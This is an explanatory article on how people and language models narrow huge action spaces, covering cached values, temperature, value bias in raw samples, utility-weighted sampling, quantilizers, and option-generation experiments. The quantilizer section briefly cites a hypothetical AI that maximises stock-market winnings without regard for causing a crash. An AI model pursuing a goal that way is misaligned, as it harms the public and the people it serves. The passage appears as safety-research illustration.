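# How agents sample from very large action spaces, and the value bias in raw language-model samples

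## The problem of too many options, and the terms needed to discuss it

An agent, meaning a person, an animal or a computer program that acts, usually has far more possible actions than it can examine, so some process must select the few it considers. Economists and psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in people. Computer scientists now study it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these programs increasingly take actions as well as produce text. One recent answer is that their output leans towards both what is common and what is good, even when the user asks only about what is common.

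Morris, Phillips and colleagues point out in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* that there are thousands of candidates for what to cook tonight. A cook could not evaluate them all in time for dinner. Language models have far more options when they write. They build text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reply of 20 tokens can take 50,000^20 forms, or about 10^94. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^20 replies would remain, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need some 3,000 years.

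An agent's *action space* is the set of all actions or outputs available to it at a given moment. A *heuristic* is any rule that requires little computation and is used instead of examining the whole action space.

### Option generation and choice

Morris and colleagues split a decision into two steps. In *option generation*, the agent generates a few candidate actions. In *choice*, it evaluates those candidates and picks one. The candidates it evaluates form the *consideration set*.

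An agent cannot choose an option that never enters its consideration set, however carefully it weighs the others. Most advice about good decisions concerns the weighing, such as how to judge consequences and compare like with like. Suppose that each time a cook thinks of a dish for tonight, there is a 1% chance that it is the best one, and that the cook thinks of five dishes independently. The chance that the best dish is among them is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%, so even a cook with flawless judgement would serve it only about one night in twenty. The cook would need 69 ideas for an even chance of thinking of it.

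Morris and colleagues propose that people use *cached values* to guide the first step. These are stored estimates of how good an action has been on average in the past. "Steak is good" is a cached value. It takes no effort to look up, but it doesn't reflect the fact that tonight's guest is a vegetarian. In their account, people think about tonight in particular only afterwards, and only choose among the dishes that cached values have already brought to mind. This saves a lot of effort but misses the best option in unusual circumstances. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed work from across the cognitive sciences and reached a similar view, that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable.

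The general idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Classical economics assumed a decision-maker who knows every alternative, can compute what follows from each, and can rank the results. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. His own model distinguishes the alternatives an organism "considers" from the larger set objectively available. In a footnote, he describes two positions from the middle of a chess game, where the next sixteen moves (eight by each player) allow roughly 10^24 legal variations. He could examine fewer than 100 of them by looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions.

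This approach came to be called *bounded rationality*, meaning behaviour that makes sense given limited information and limited ability to compute. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon named search and *satisficing* as its two central concepts. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, considers alternatives as they turn up, and takes the first that reaches that level. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide that $15,000 is enough and accept the first offer at or above it. Satisficing specifies when to stop searching but not the order in which alternatives arrive, and that order can determine which one the satisficer chooses.

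### How a language model produces a sample

In a language model the counterpart of "coming to mind" is a computation that anyone can write down. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four words for the sake of the example. The network first gives each word a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores *u* into probabilities *p*:

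p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is a setting called *temperature*, which equals 1 by default. Drawing a *sample* means picking one token at random according to these probabilities. The program adds that token to the text, computes new probabilities, and draws again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers.

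Temperature controls how strongly the likeliest tokens dominate. The four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin comes out as follows:

| Next word | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

When the temperature is close to zero, the program nearly always produces the most likely word. At high temperatures, the four words become almost equally likely. Changing the temperature never changes their ranking, so it cannot make an unlikely answer the most likely one.

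Lowering the temperature can, however, change the average of a model's answers. Suppose a model answers a question about hours of television with 1, 2, 3, 4 or 8, each a single token, with probabilities 0.20, 0.35, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10. Its answers average 2.85 hours. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of 8 from 0.10 to about 0.04, and the average falls to about 2.4. This happens without any reference to what is good for anyone, so a gap between the average of a model's samples and the true average is not enough by itself to show a pull towards an ideal.

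The probabilities also depend on how developers trained the model. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Given a request, it may continue the text instead of answering. Jurafsky and Martin show an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. A *tuned model* is the same network after further training. Developers first train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. Then they train it on pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, making the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. A third stage, now common, rewards correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as sums.

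A base model's probabilities reflect what people write, which can differ from how often things happen in the world. For example, people write about television partly to complain that others watch too much of it. A tuned model's probabilities also reflect what the raters liked. A value judgement could enter at either stage.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, a language model becomes an agent when developers add actions to the things it can generate. It might generate a command to search the web or order supplies, which other software then carries out. The model still works by predicting tokens. When the software executes the first command drawn, generating an option and choosing it are the same step, and the consideration set has one member. An output used this way, without checking, re-weighting or comparison, is a *raw sample*. Other designs draw several candidates and judge them at a later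 stage. The probabilities of drawing each candidate are then a *proposal distribution*, and the arithmetic of the forgetful cook applies to it unchanged.

### The average, the ideal and the sample

In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) divide a model's samples into two components. The *descriptive component* is the part explained by how common or likely a value is, and the *prescriptive component* is the part explained by how good or ideal a value is held to be. Suppose a model is asked many times how many hours of television a person watches in a day. If its answers had only a descriptive component, they would average out to the amount people actually watch. With only a prescriptive component, every answer would be the recommended amount.

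To look for a mixture, the researchers put three questions to a model, each in a fresh conversation. They ask for the average number of hours a person watches, for the ideal number, and then simply for the number. The replies are the *reported average* A, the *reported ideal* I and the *sample* S. From these they compute

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

where the sign is +1 if the average lies above the ideal and −1 if it lies below. *Alpha* is thus the distance from average to sample, and it comes out positive when the sample lies on the ideal's side. For television, GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, gave an average of 3.36 hours, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25. Alpha is 0.11 hours, less than seven minutes. Dividing by the distance between average and ideal puts different quantities on one scale, and here gives 0.07: the sample has gone 7% of the way. In an earlier study with human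 participants the corresponding figures were 3.38, 1.63 and 2.87, so that people's answers had gone 29% of the way.

The GPT-4 figures illustrate the arithmetic but support little else. The table they come from also lists a sample of 3.70 calories eaten in a day, against a reported average of 2,400, so something is wrong in its column of samples. The "ideal" in this method is the number the model produces when asked for an ideal, not a standard of goodness that anyone has located inside the network.

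A *value bias* is a shift of samples away from the average and towards the ideal. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, by Sivaprasad and colleagues, claims that language models generally have this bias, and that a descriptive and a prescriptive component together drive what they sample. Its evidence comes from experiments with an invented hobby and with several hundred familiar quantities. The final version appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of a leading computational linguistics conference. A value bias is more surprising in a base model, which has only learned to predict text, than in people, whose goals could explain why good options come to mind first.

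Sivaprasad and colleagues (2025) state on their project page that any agent that relies on raw samples inherits the bias. For example, an agent that estimates how long a task will take and acts on the first number it draws would tend to plan too optimistically.

The claim applies to models that answer immediately, without first writing out a chain of reasoning. Jurafsky and Martin note that current models write such chains by default, which gives a model a chance to notice a skewed first number before it affects the answer. The model may still miss it, because the reasoning is itself a series of samples.

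### What a requested number can mean

Whether a value bias is a fault depends on what the user wanted, and a request for "a number" can mean several things.

Someone simulating a population needs a *random draw from reality*. A thousand requests for one person's daily viewing should return a thousand different people, including some who watch nothing and some who watch for eight hours. No single reply can be wrong, since somebody does watch for eight hours, but the collection is wrong if its centre or spread differs from the real one. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, an early study of models as samplers, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin warned that individually good outputs may still form an unsatisfactory distribution.

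Asking for a *typical value* is different. A journalist who asks how much television people watch wants a figure at or near the average, and wants the same figure every time. A model that always replied "about three and a half hours" would be useful to the journalist but would ruin the simulation.

With a *recommendation* the user wants to know how much would be sensible, and what most people do is beside the point.

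The drift towards the ideal is an error when the user wants a random draw or a typical value. It may suit a recommendation, provided that the model's ideal is also the user's, but even then asking for the ideal directly is better than taking a raw sample. A user who wanted advice on how much television to watch would get 3.25 hours from GPT-4's sample, but 1.85 hours by asking for its ideal.

The wording of the question often doesn't make clear which of these the user means. The researchers' third question, about how many hours a person watches in a day, mentions neither chance nor advice. Most people would read it as a request for a typical value, in which case a sample that leans towards the ideal is wrong. A request for a model to pick a value is more ambiguous, because people pick things at random and also pick what they like best.

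## Formal models of an agent that cannot consider everything

Evaluating an option takes time that an agent could have spent acting. Morris and colleagues quantified this trade-off in a simulation to find out when an agent should use cached values to pick a few actions and evaluate only those.

### Habit, planning and a mixture of the two

The simulated agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up cached values takes no time, working out one action's value in the current situation takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. The agent keeps choosing and acting until time runs out, and its score is the total reward.

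An exhaustive planner uses 1,000 units on evaluation and the last 25 on performing the best action, so it acts once. A purely habitual agent evaluates nothing and always performs the action with the highest cached value, so it acts 1,025/25 = 41 times. A mixed agent takes the m actions with the highest cached values as its consideration set, evaluates only those, and performs the best of them. It makes 1,025/(25 + m) choices, or about 34 when m is 5.

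How good each choice is depends on how well cached values predict present ones. The researchers gave every action two random numbers, a cached value and a present value, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They set the correlation between the two at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and averaged over 10,000 agents at each correlation. With a correlation of 1, the present situation makes no difference, so habit works best. At each lower correlation, the best consideration set held between 2 and 12 actions.

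A rough calculation for a correlation of 0.5 shows where the advantage comes from:

| Agent | Average reward per choice | Choices | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure habit | 1.62 | 41 | 66 |
| Evaluates the five actions with the highest cached values | 2.45 | 34 | 84 |
| Evaluates five random actions | 1.16 | 34 | 40 |
| Exhaustive planning | 3.24 | 1 | 3 |

The highest of 1,000 cached values is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. At this correlation, the same action's expected value in the present situation is only half that, so habit yields an average of 1.62 per choice. The actions with the five highest cached values are worth about 1.43 on average, half their cached average of about 2.85. Evaluating all five and picking the best raises this to about 2.4. The best of five random actions, which have an average value of 0, is worth only 1.16 on average.

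The cached values exclude 995 mostly mediocre actions without the agent having to consider them, whereas a random filter excludes good and bad actions alike. Considering more random actions raises the total to at most about 45, with a set of about eleven, which is still less than the total from habit.

This result does not always hold. If the correlation were zero, cached values would filter actions no better than chance, and if it were negative, they would do worse. Morris and colleagues found that when the correlation is 0.5 and performing an action takes 5 units instead of 25, acting out of habit often does better than thinking first. With only 20 possible actions and 100 units needed to perform one, exhaustive planning does nearly as well as the mixture.

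The result also depends on how the agents are scored. The exhaustive planner makes the best single choice in the table but loses because it makes only one. Morris and colleagues say they are not modelling once-in-a-lifetime decisions, such as where to go to college, for which a long search may be worth the time. They also assume that the agent can instantly find the top few among 1,000 cached values, and that these values are already accurate averages, which a person who has eaten in a city only twice would not have.

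### Likelihood multiplied by value

The simulated agent always considers the same top few actions. People and language models consider different actions from one occasion to the next, so a model of them needs to include the probability that each action is considered.

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, compared two ways of combining a score for how common an option is with a score for how good it is. Adding the scores would let a superb but almost unheard-of dish come to mind often. Multiplying them requires a dish to be both reasonably common and reasonably good, because a score near zero keeps the product low. Multiplication fitted their participants' answers better. Sivaprasad and colleagues do not say, when stating their theory, whether the descriptive and prescriptive components add or multiply.

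A convenient version of the product is

P(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(v(x))

where p(x) is how likely the value x is, v(x) is how good it is, and ∝ means "proportional to". The exponential keeps the second factor positive and turns differences in value into ratios: one extra unit of v multiplies the chance of coming to mind by about 2.7. If v is the same everywhere, P is simply p, and samples have only a descriptive component. The same formula also turns up in the theory of preference training, with p as the model before training.

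The simplest case to solve is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a value that rises in a straight line, v(x) = kx. Then

P(x) ∝ exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ² + kx)

Collecting the terms in x turns the exponent into −(x − μ − kσ²)²/2σ² plus a constant. The result is another normal distribution with the same variance, σ², but value has shifted its mean from μ to μ + kσ².

In one experiment by Bear and colleagues, people saw how many minutes a week others spent on an invented hobby. The minutes were drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. In the condition where more was healthier, the goodness function that best fitted the answers rose by 0.084 per minute. The formula therefore gives a shift of 0.084 × 15² = 18.9 minutes, and so a mean of 63.9. This overstates the effect, because the fitted function stops rising at 80 minutes and levels off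 above zero at the low end. With both features included, the mean of the product is about 57.

The shift in the formula is proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the shift. A value bias should therefore be large for things that vary a lot, such as hours of television, and small for things that hardly vary, even if people care equally about both.

Many quantities have a best value, which a straight line cannot represent. Suppose instead that value peaks at an ideal I and falls away on both sides as v(x) = −(x − I)²/2w², where a large w means that departures from the ideal matter little. The product is again normal, and its mean lies a fraction σ²/(σ² + w²) of the way from the average to the ideal. With an average of 45, a standard deviation of 15, an ideal of 80 and w equal to 30, the fraction is 0.2, so the mean is 52. The standard deviation falls slightly,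 to 13.4. If the reported numbers are accurate, alpha divided by the distance from average to ideal measures this fraction.

An exponent β on the first factor describes an agent that leans harder on what is common:

P(x) ∝ p(x)^β × exp(v(x))

Raising a normal distribution to the power β divides its variance by β, so sharpening p alone narrows the spread and reduces the shift caused by value. In the hobby example, setting β = 4 reduces the standard deviation from 15 to 7.5 and the shift from 18.9 minutes to 4.7.

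Lowering a language model's temperature, by contrast, sharpens the entire product, because temperature acts on the finished probabilities, which already contain both factors. The value slope becomes βk and the variance becomes σ²/β, so their product is still kσ². At a temperature of 0.5 (β = 2), the standard deviation falls from 15 to 10.6 but the mean stays at 63.9, so the samples agree more closely but are just as far off on average. This holds exactly only when the answers fit in one token and the curve is symmetrical, which the curve for the television answers in the previous section was not.

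### Why over-representing extremes can be rational

After bringing an action to mind, the agent must still estimate what it is worth. If the action has many possible outcomes, the agent can imagine only a few of them. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, asked which outcomes such an agent should imagine.

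The obvious policy of imagining outcomes as often as they really happen fails badly when a rare outcome matters a great deal. In one example, a Russian roulette player survives with probability 5/6 and gains a thrill worth 1 unit, or dies with probability 1/6 and loses a billion units. An agent that imagines a single round will usually imagine surviving, and so will play. To refuse at least 99.99% of the time, it would have to imagine 51 rounds. If a disaster had a probability of one in a million, the agent would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of thinking of it at least once.

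Their alternative, *utility-weighted sampling*, draws outcomes with probability

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where u(o) is the utility of outcome o, meaning how good or bad it is, and ū is the average utility in similar past decisions. Outcomes far from the usual, in either direction, come up more often than they occur. In Russian roulette the first imagined round is then almost certain to be a fatal one, and a single sample is enough.

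The justification is statistical. An estimate's expected squared error is its variance (how much it changes from one attempt to the next) plus the square of its bias (how far off it is on average). With only a few samples, an unbiased estimate of a lopsided gamble varies so much that it is nearly useless. Lieder and colleagues show that sampling in proportion to extremity, measured from the gamble's true average, minimizes the variance. The agent doesn't know the true average, because that is what it is trying to estimate, so it uses ū instead.

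A milder gamble shows how the correction works. A ticket has a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1, and the alternative is a certain $1. Relative to the certain dollar, the ticket gains $98 or loses $2, for an average gain of 0.1 × 98 − 0.9 × 2 = $8. An agent that imagines two outcomes at their true frequencies thinks of the win only 19% of the time, and otherwise turns down a good bet. With ū at zero, utility-weighted sampling draws the win with probability 9.8/(9.8 + 1.8), or 84%. If the agent then just counts whether wins or losses came to mind more often, and tosses a coin when they tie, it takes the ticket 84% of the time.

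Estimating what the ticket is worth is a different problem from deciding whether to buy it. The plain average of utility-weighted samples is about 82, about ten times the true value. To correct it, the agent multiplies each sample by p(o)/q(o), its true probability divided by the probability with which the agent drew it. A win then counts as 98 × 0.118 = 11.6 and a loss as −2 × 5.8 = −11.6. Wins make up 84.5% of the draws and losses 15.5%, so the weighted average is 0.845 × 11.6 − 0.155 × 11.6 = 8, the true value. The weights exactly cancel the over-sampling because q(o) × p(o)/q(o) = p(o).

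To compute exact weights, the agent must know q exactly, including the total it must divide by to make the probabilities sum to one. Lieder and colleagues assume that it does not, so their agent divides each weight by the sum of the weights of the samples it has drawn. The resulting estimate is still biased towards extremes, and the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples. An agent that acts on a single sample cannot reduce the bias this way, because the sample's weight is divided by itself and always equals one.

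Unlike a value bias, this over-sampling favours terrible outcomes as much as wonderful ones. To test for it, Lieder and colleagues asked people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015 and how extreme each event was. The more extreme the event, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency (rank correlation 0.46). They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and slightly underestimated headaches. But murder is also rare, and a rare event leaves more room for overestimation. Lieder and colleagues also cite experiments that avoid this problem by using equally frequent outcomes, and people in those experiments still recalled the extreme outcomes more often.

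People can also give too little weight to an extreme outcome, such as a disaster, if it is rare. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* describes an experiment in which people learned about gambles by trying them. They gave extreme outcomes too much weight and rare outcomes too little, and rarity had a considerably larger effect.

### What a judge inherits from its proposals

The judge that picks from an agent's proposals might be a person, a scoring program or a second call to a language model. Whether the agent inherits a bias in its proposal distribution depends on both the judge and the number of candidates.

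The calculation for the cook's five dishes carries over to any option. If it has probability p on each draw, it appears at least once among n independent draws with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

No judge can choose the option more often than this. The expression is at most np, so a judge with n candidates can make an option at most n times as likely as it was in the proposals. If an option has zero probability in the proposals, no judge can choose it.

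Suppose that a bias cuts an option's probability from 10% to 2%. With five draws, its chance of reaching the judge falls from 41% to about 10%. Restoring the 41% chance takes about 26 draws. For rare options, the number of draws needed is roughly inversely proportional to the option's probability, so an option made five times rarer needs about five times as many draws.

A shift that looks small can reduce the probability of tail values by much more than this. In the hobby example, the probability of a value below 30 minutes is about 16% before value influences the distribution and about 1.2% after the mean shifts to 63.9. The chance that five draws include at least one such value falls from 58% to 6%. If the right answer for a particular person is 25 minutes, even a perfect judge choosing among five draws from the shifted distribution will usually have no suitable option.

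How much of the bias an agent inherits therefore depends on how many candidates it samples and how it judges them. An agent that acts on a raw sample has n = 1 and inherits the full bias. A judge with many candidates and accurate information about the present situation can undo most of it, and a judge with information about the proposals' bias can give extra weight to under-represented candidates, as in the ticket example. A judge with the same bias as the proposals increases that bias. If the judge picks from a large pool with probability proportional to exp(v(x)), and the proposals already contain that factor, the result is p(x) × exp(2v(x)), and in the normal case the shift doubles.

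All of this assumes independent draws. Separate runs of a language model on the same question are independent, but five suggestions in one reply are not, because the model conditions each suggestion on the earlier ones. This may help if the model avoids repeating itself, or hurt if it makes the later suggestions too similar to the first.

### Quantilizers and the distribution they start from

Considering more candidates helps a good judge find a better option, but it also makes a flawed judge more likely to pick one that scores well and does harm. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives the example of a program whose only goal is to win money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent that limits this danger by not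 searching too hard for the highest-scoring option.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probabilities that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the distribution, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the top-ranked action.

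MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. A familiar objection to satisficers is that they could build a maximizer to do the job, since that would meet their aspiration level. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this as long as the base distribution gives such actions very low probability.

The guarantee follows from how the agent picks. Write p(a) for the base probability of action a. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction q and scales up what remains so that it sums to one, which means dividing by q. Its probability of taking any action is therefore either zero or p(a)/q (or something in between, for an action on the boundary). Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including costs that nobody has thought of. Then

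expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the base

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. An agent that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The agent needs no knowledge of c for this to hold. The worst case occurs when all the cost lies among the top-ranked actions, as it would if harmful shortcuts were the surest way to a high score.

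No rule that offers the same protection has a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. To guarantee the 1/q bound against every possible cost, a rule must keep each action's probability at or below p(a)/q, because a cost attached only to an action above that limit would break the bound. A quantilizer gets the most utility within these limits by giving the best action its maximum allowed probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

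Picking the best of n draws from the base distribution comes close to quantilizing. As shown above, it can make no action more than n times as likely, so its expected cost is at most n times that of the base. But it selects somewhat lower-ranked actions on average than a quantilizer with the same bound. The best of ten draws averages about the 91st percentile of the base, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages the 95th.

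How small q should be depends on how much hidden harm the base contains. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) splits an action's true value into an explicit score and a hidden part that the designer failed to write down. Carey assumes that the hidden part can only lower the true value, and that the average reduction under the base is at most some known amount. He justifies this bound by arguing that a teacher who forgets to mention some mistakes should at least not make them often.

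Suppose that explicit scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the average hidden cost is 1. Imitation guarantees an average true value of 50 − 1 = 49. Picking from the top 10% guarantees 95 − 10 = 85. Picking from the top 1% guarantees only 99.5 − 100 = −0.5, because narrowing from 10% to 1% raises the average score by 4.5 but can add 90 to the average hidden cost. The best guarantee is about 86, from picking from roughly the top 14%.

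Carey's assumption excludes large hidden benefits, which real actions often have. He shows that only pure imitation has any guarantee if hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited. The base may do well overall because its large losses and gains offset each other, and a quantilizer could keep the losses while dropping the gains. But if losses are limited and gains are not, maximizing can be the better policy.

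Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly over repeated decisions. For example, two medicines might be harmless separately but dangerous together. An agent with q = 0.1 can make each choice up to 10 times as likely as the base would, so it can make the combination up to 100 times as likely. Over ten decisions, the factor can reach ten billion. Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps restores the original bound, but the agent then has far more options to rank. *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

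Every version of the guarantee is relative to the agent's base distribution. If a disaster has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it with a probability of at most one in 10,000 per decision. If the base probability is one in a thousand, the bound rises to one in ten.

A language model is a natural candidate for the base distribution, since it assigns probabilities to what people might write or do. With a value bias, though, it no longer represents ordinary human behaviour, and the bound on harm relative to that behaviour must include the factor by which the bias changes the probabilities. In the hobby example, the shift makes values near 90 minutes about 20 times as common. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that starts from the shifted distribution still causes at most 10 times the expected harm of sampling from that distribution. Compared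 with the original distribution, it could cause about 200 times the expected harm if all the harm lay near 90 minutes, and more if the harm lay at higher values, because the factor exp(kx) grows with x.

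## Studies of which options people and animals consider

The simulation in the previous section showed that filtering options by cached value would often help, but not that anyone does it. Morris and colleagues tested whether people do this in nine experiments with 3,972 participants after exclusions. In ordinary life, options that are good in general are usually good in a given situation too, so the experiments had to separate an option's general value from its value in the situation.

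### Dinner after dental surgery

In the first experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and that for one night they had to avoid seeds, moist foods and anything that needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook. Then they listed every dish that had come to mind, up to eight, including those they had rejected at once. Finally, they rated each dish from 1 to 7, once for how much they liked it in general and once for how good it would be that night. The two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

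General liking predicted what came to mind much better than suitability did. Of the dishes people listed, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability that night, the figures were 49% and 33%. With both ratings in one regression, the standardised coefficient was 0.47 for liking and 0.16 for suitability. (This coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs when one rating is one standard deviation higher and the other is unchanged.) Suitability better predicted which of the listed dishes people chose. Of the chosen dishes, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability, and general liking made no significant difference. In a second version, people cooked for a friend on crutches and would not eat the food themselves. The coefficients for what came to mind were then 0.57 for liking and 0.17 for suitability.

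These coefficients depend on the assumption that each person could have thought of as many above-average dishes as below-average ones. The researchers saw only the dishes that came to mind. Under their assumption, and ignoring dishes rated exactly average, a liked dish was about five times as likely to come to mind as a disliked one (66 to 13). But people may mostly know dishes that they like. If 70% of the dishes they could have thought of were liked, a liked dish would be only about twice as likely to come to mind, and at 84%, liked and disliked dishes would be equally likely. Morris and colleagues argue that rewards in real life tend to be skewed the other way, with many mediocre options and few excellent ones, but they concede that food may be different.

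People eat what they like, so liked dishes may come to mind only because they are familiar. A third experiment added a rating of how often people ate each dish. Liking again had the largest coefficient, 0.34, against 0.12 for frequency and 0.10 for suitability. But liking and frequency had a correlation of 0.58, and when two ratings overlap that much, a regression tends to give too much credit to the one people can report more accurately, which here may well be liking.

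### Months with invented values

The researchers avoided both problems by using the months of the year, because everybody knows all twelve and their values could be arbitrary. For each participant, they randomly assigned each month a value between 1 and 12 points. Participants then chose between pairs of months 132 times and collected the points for the months they chose. Next, they had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and later letters earned more money. The best answer was May. The instructions made clear that the points no longer mattered. Afterwards, participants marked which of the twelve months had come to mind.

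Months with more points came to mind more often, but the effect was small. In the first experiment, the odds for the best month were about 1.4 times the odds for the worst. If a month worth 1 point had a 30% chance of coming to mind, a month worth 12 points would have had a 38% chance. The effect appeared again in a preregistered replication and in a third experiment, but all three results only narrowly reached statistical significance. The third experiment also included months that differed in how often people had chosen them but not in their points, and this difference had no discernible effect. After a month had come to mind, its points did not detectably influence whether people chose it.

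The worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, consistent with Lieder and colleagues' account of how people over-represent extremes. To test whether people were thinking of months with large numbers rather than good months, Morris and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 1,787 people after exclusions, in which half the participants lost between 1 and 12 points for each month instead of gaining points. If large numbers were the whole explanation, the months with the largest losses should have come to mind most often, but they did not. The months with the smallest losses had no clear advantage either. The effect of value, in log-odds per point, was 0.021 with gains and 0.004 with losses, and the latter was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that tendencies to think of good options and of extreme ones may have cancelled out, or that only gains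 contribute to the values that guide option generation.

In the last two experiments, researchers asked some people for bad options. In one, 387 people imagined that someone had offered to cook for them, and named either the meal they would most want or the one they would least want. People searching for a disliked meal were over six times more likely to report thinking of a liked food than people searching for a liked meal were to report thinking of a disliked one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that value is just a search filter. If it were, people should be able to search for bad meals as easily as for good ones, just as a car buyer can look for cars under $20,000 as easily as for cars over $20,000. The other experiment, which used months instead of meals, had a similar result, but the researchers call it preliminary because only one of its two batches of data gave a significant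 result.

All nine experiments relied on people remembering afterwards what they had thought of. Morris and colleagues preferred this to having people think aloud, which could have changed the decision. In a pilot study with 599 people, participants reported an average of 3.7 foods, and those who had 25 seconds to decide reported about 0.7 more than those who had 5, so the reports do reflect the search to some extent. But people may also remember thinking of a favourite dish more easily than one they rejected in half a second, and a month that earned 12 points may feel familiar enough that they answer "yes" on the checklist even if they hadn't thought of it. Either error would look like an effect of cached value. The reports also miss any option discarded before the person becomes aware of it.

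### Actions that seem impossible

People may leave some options out of the consideration set because, at first glance, they don't treat them as possible. *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) studied this by comparing quick judgements with considered ones. In an example from the materials, given in Phillips (2017), Josh is on his way to the airport when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. Participants judge whether it is possible for him to hail a taxi, fix the car by banging on it, teleport, sneak onto public transport, or sell his car in exchange for a ride.

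The studies used 144 such events, some ordinary and others improbable, physically impossible, immoral or irrational. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the rest had no time limit. Participants with time to reflect rarely called the immoral and irrational actions impossible. Those under time pressure did so almost 40% of the time, according to *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips's summary for general readers in TheScienceBreaker. Time pressure hardly changed answers about ordinary actions.

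*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, by Acierno, Mischel and Phillips, repeated the experiment with 240 actions and again found the effect for immoral and irrational ones. The results count against two other explanations, that rushed people guess or that they say "no" when in doubt. People under time pressure were more willing to call physically impossible actions possible, which doesn't fit a general tendency to say "no". Guessing should weaken the correlations between different judgements about the same action, such as whether it is possible and whether it is acceptable, but time pressure strengthened them.

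It is harder to tell whether people exclude these actions because they are wrong or because they are rare. A separate group that rated the actions for Acierno and colleagues judged the immoral ones almost as improbable as those designed to be improbable. Few stranded drivers hijack a passing car, so a filter based only on likelihood would remove many of the same actions. Some evidence suggests that the degree of wrongness matters. In *The moral landscape of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the basic effect in a study whose plan a journal had reviewed in advance, and found that the effect varied with how immoral the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also expected the effect to follow the rules of war, under which soldiers may kill combatants but not civilians, but the war setting did not change it as they had predicted.

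These experiments also measure how people judge actions they read on a screen, which is slightly different from how they generate options. A person who quickly calls theft impossible probably doesn't think of stealing when stranded, but the studies don't test this.

In their 2019 review, Phillips and colleagues use findings like these to argue that the habit comes from decision-making, where it is useful, and carries over to tasks that involve no choice, such as judging what caused an accident. Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips, in a paper listed by Phillips's laboratory, PhilLab, found that whether people say someone was forced to act depends on both how good and how common that person's alternatives were. *Inverse option generation*, also listed by PhilLab, reports that people can infer someone's values from the options that came to that person's mind, even options the person didn't choose.

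### Stopping at a large loss

The possible sequences in a multi-step plan branch like a tree, and people can stop considering a branch partway along. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied when people do this. Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys, and each move won or lost points. Volunteers planned two to eight moves at a time, so they had up to 256 sequences to compare. Some moves had a large loss of 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the volunteer's group, while the largest gain was 140 points for every group.

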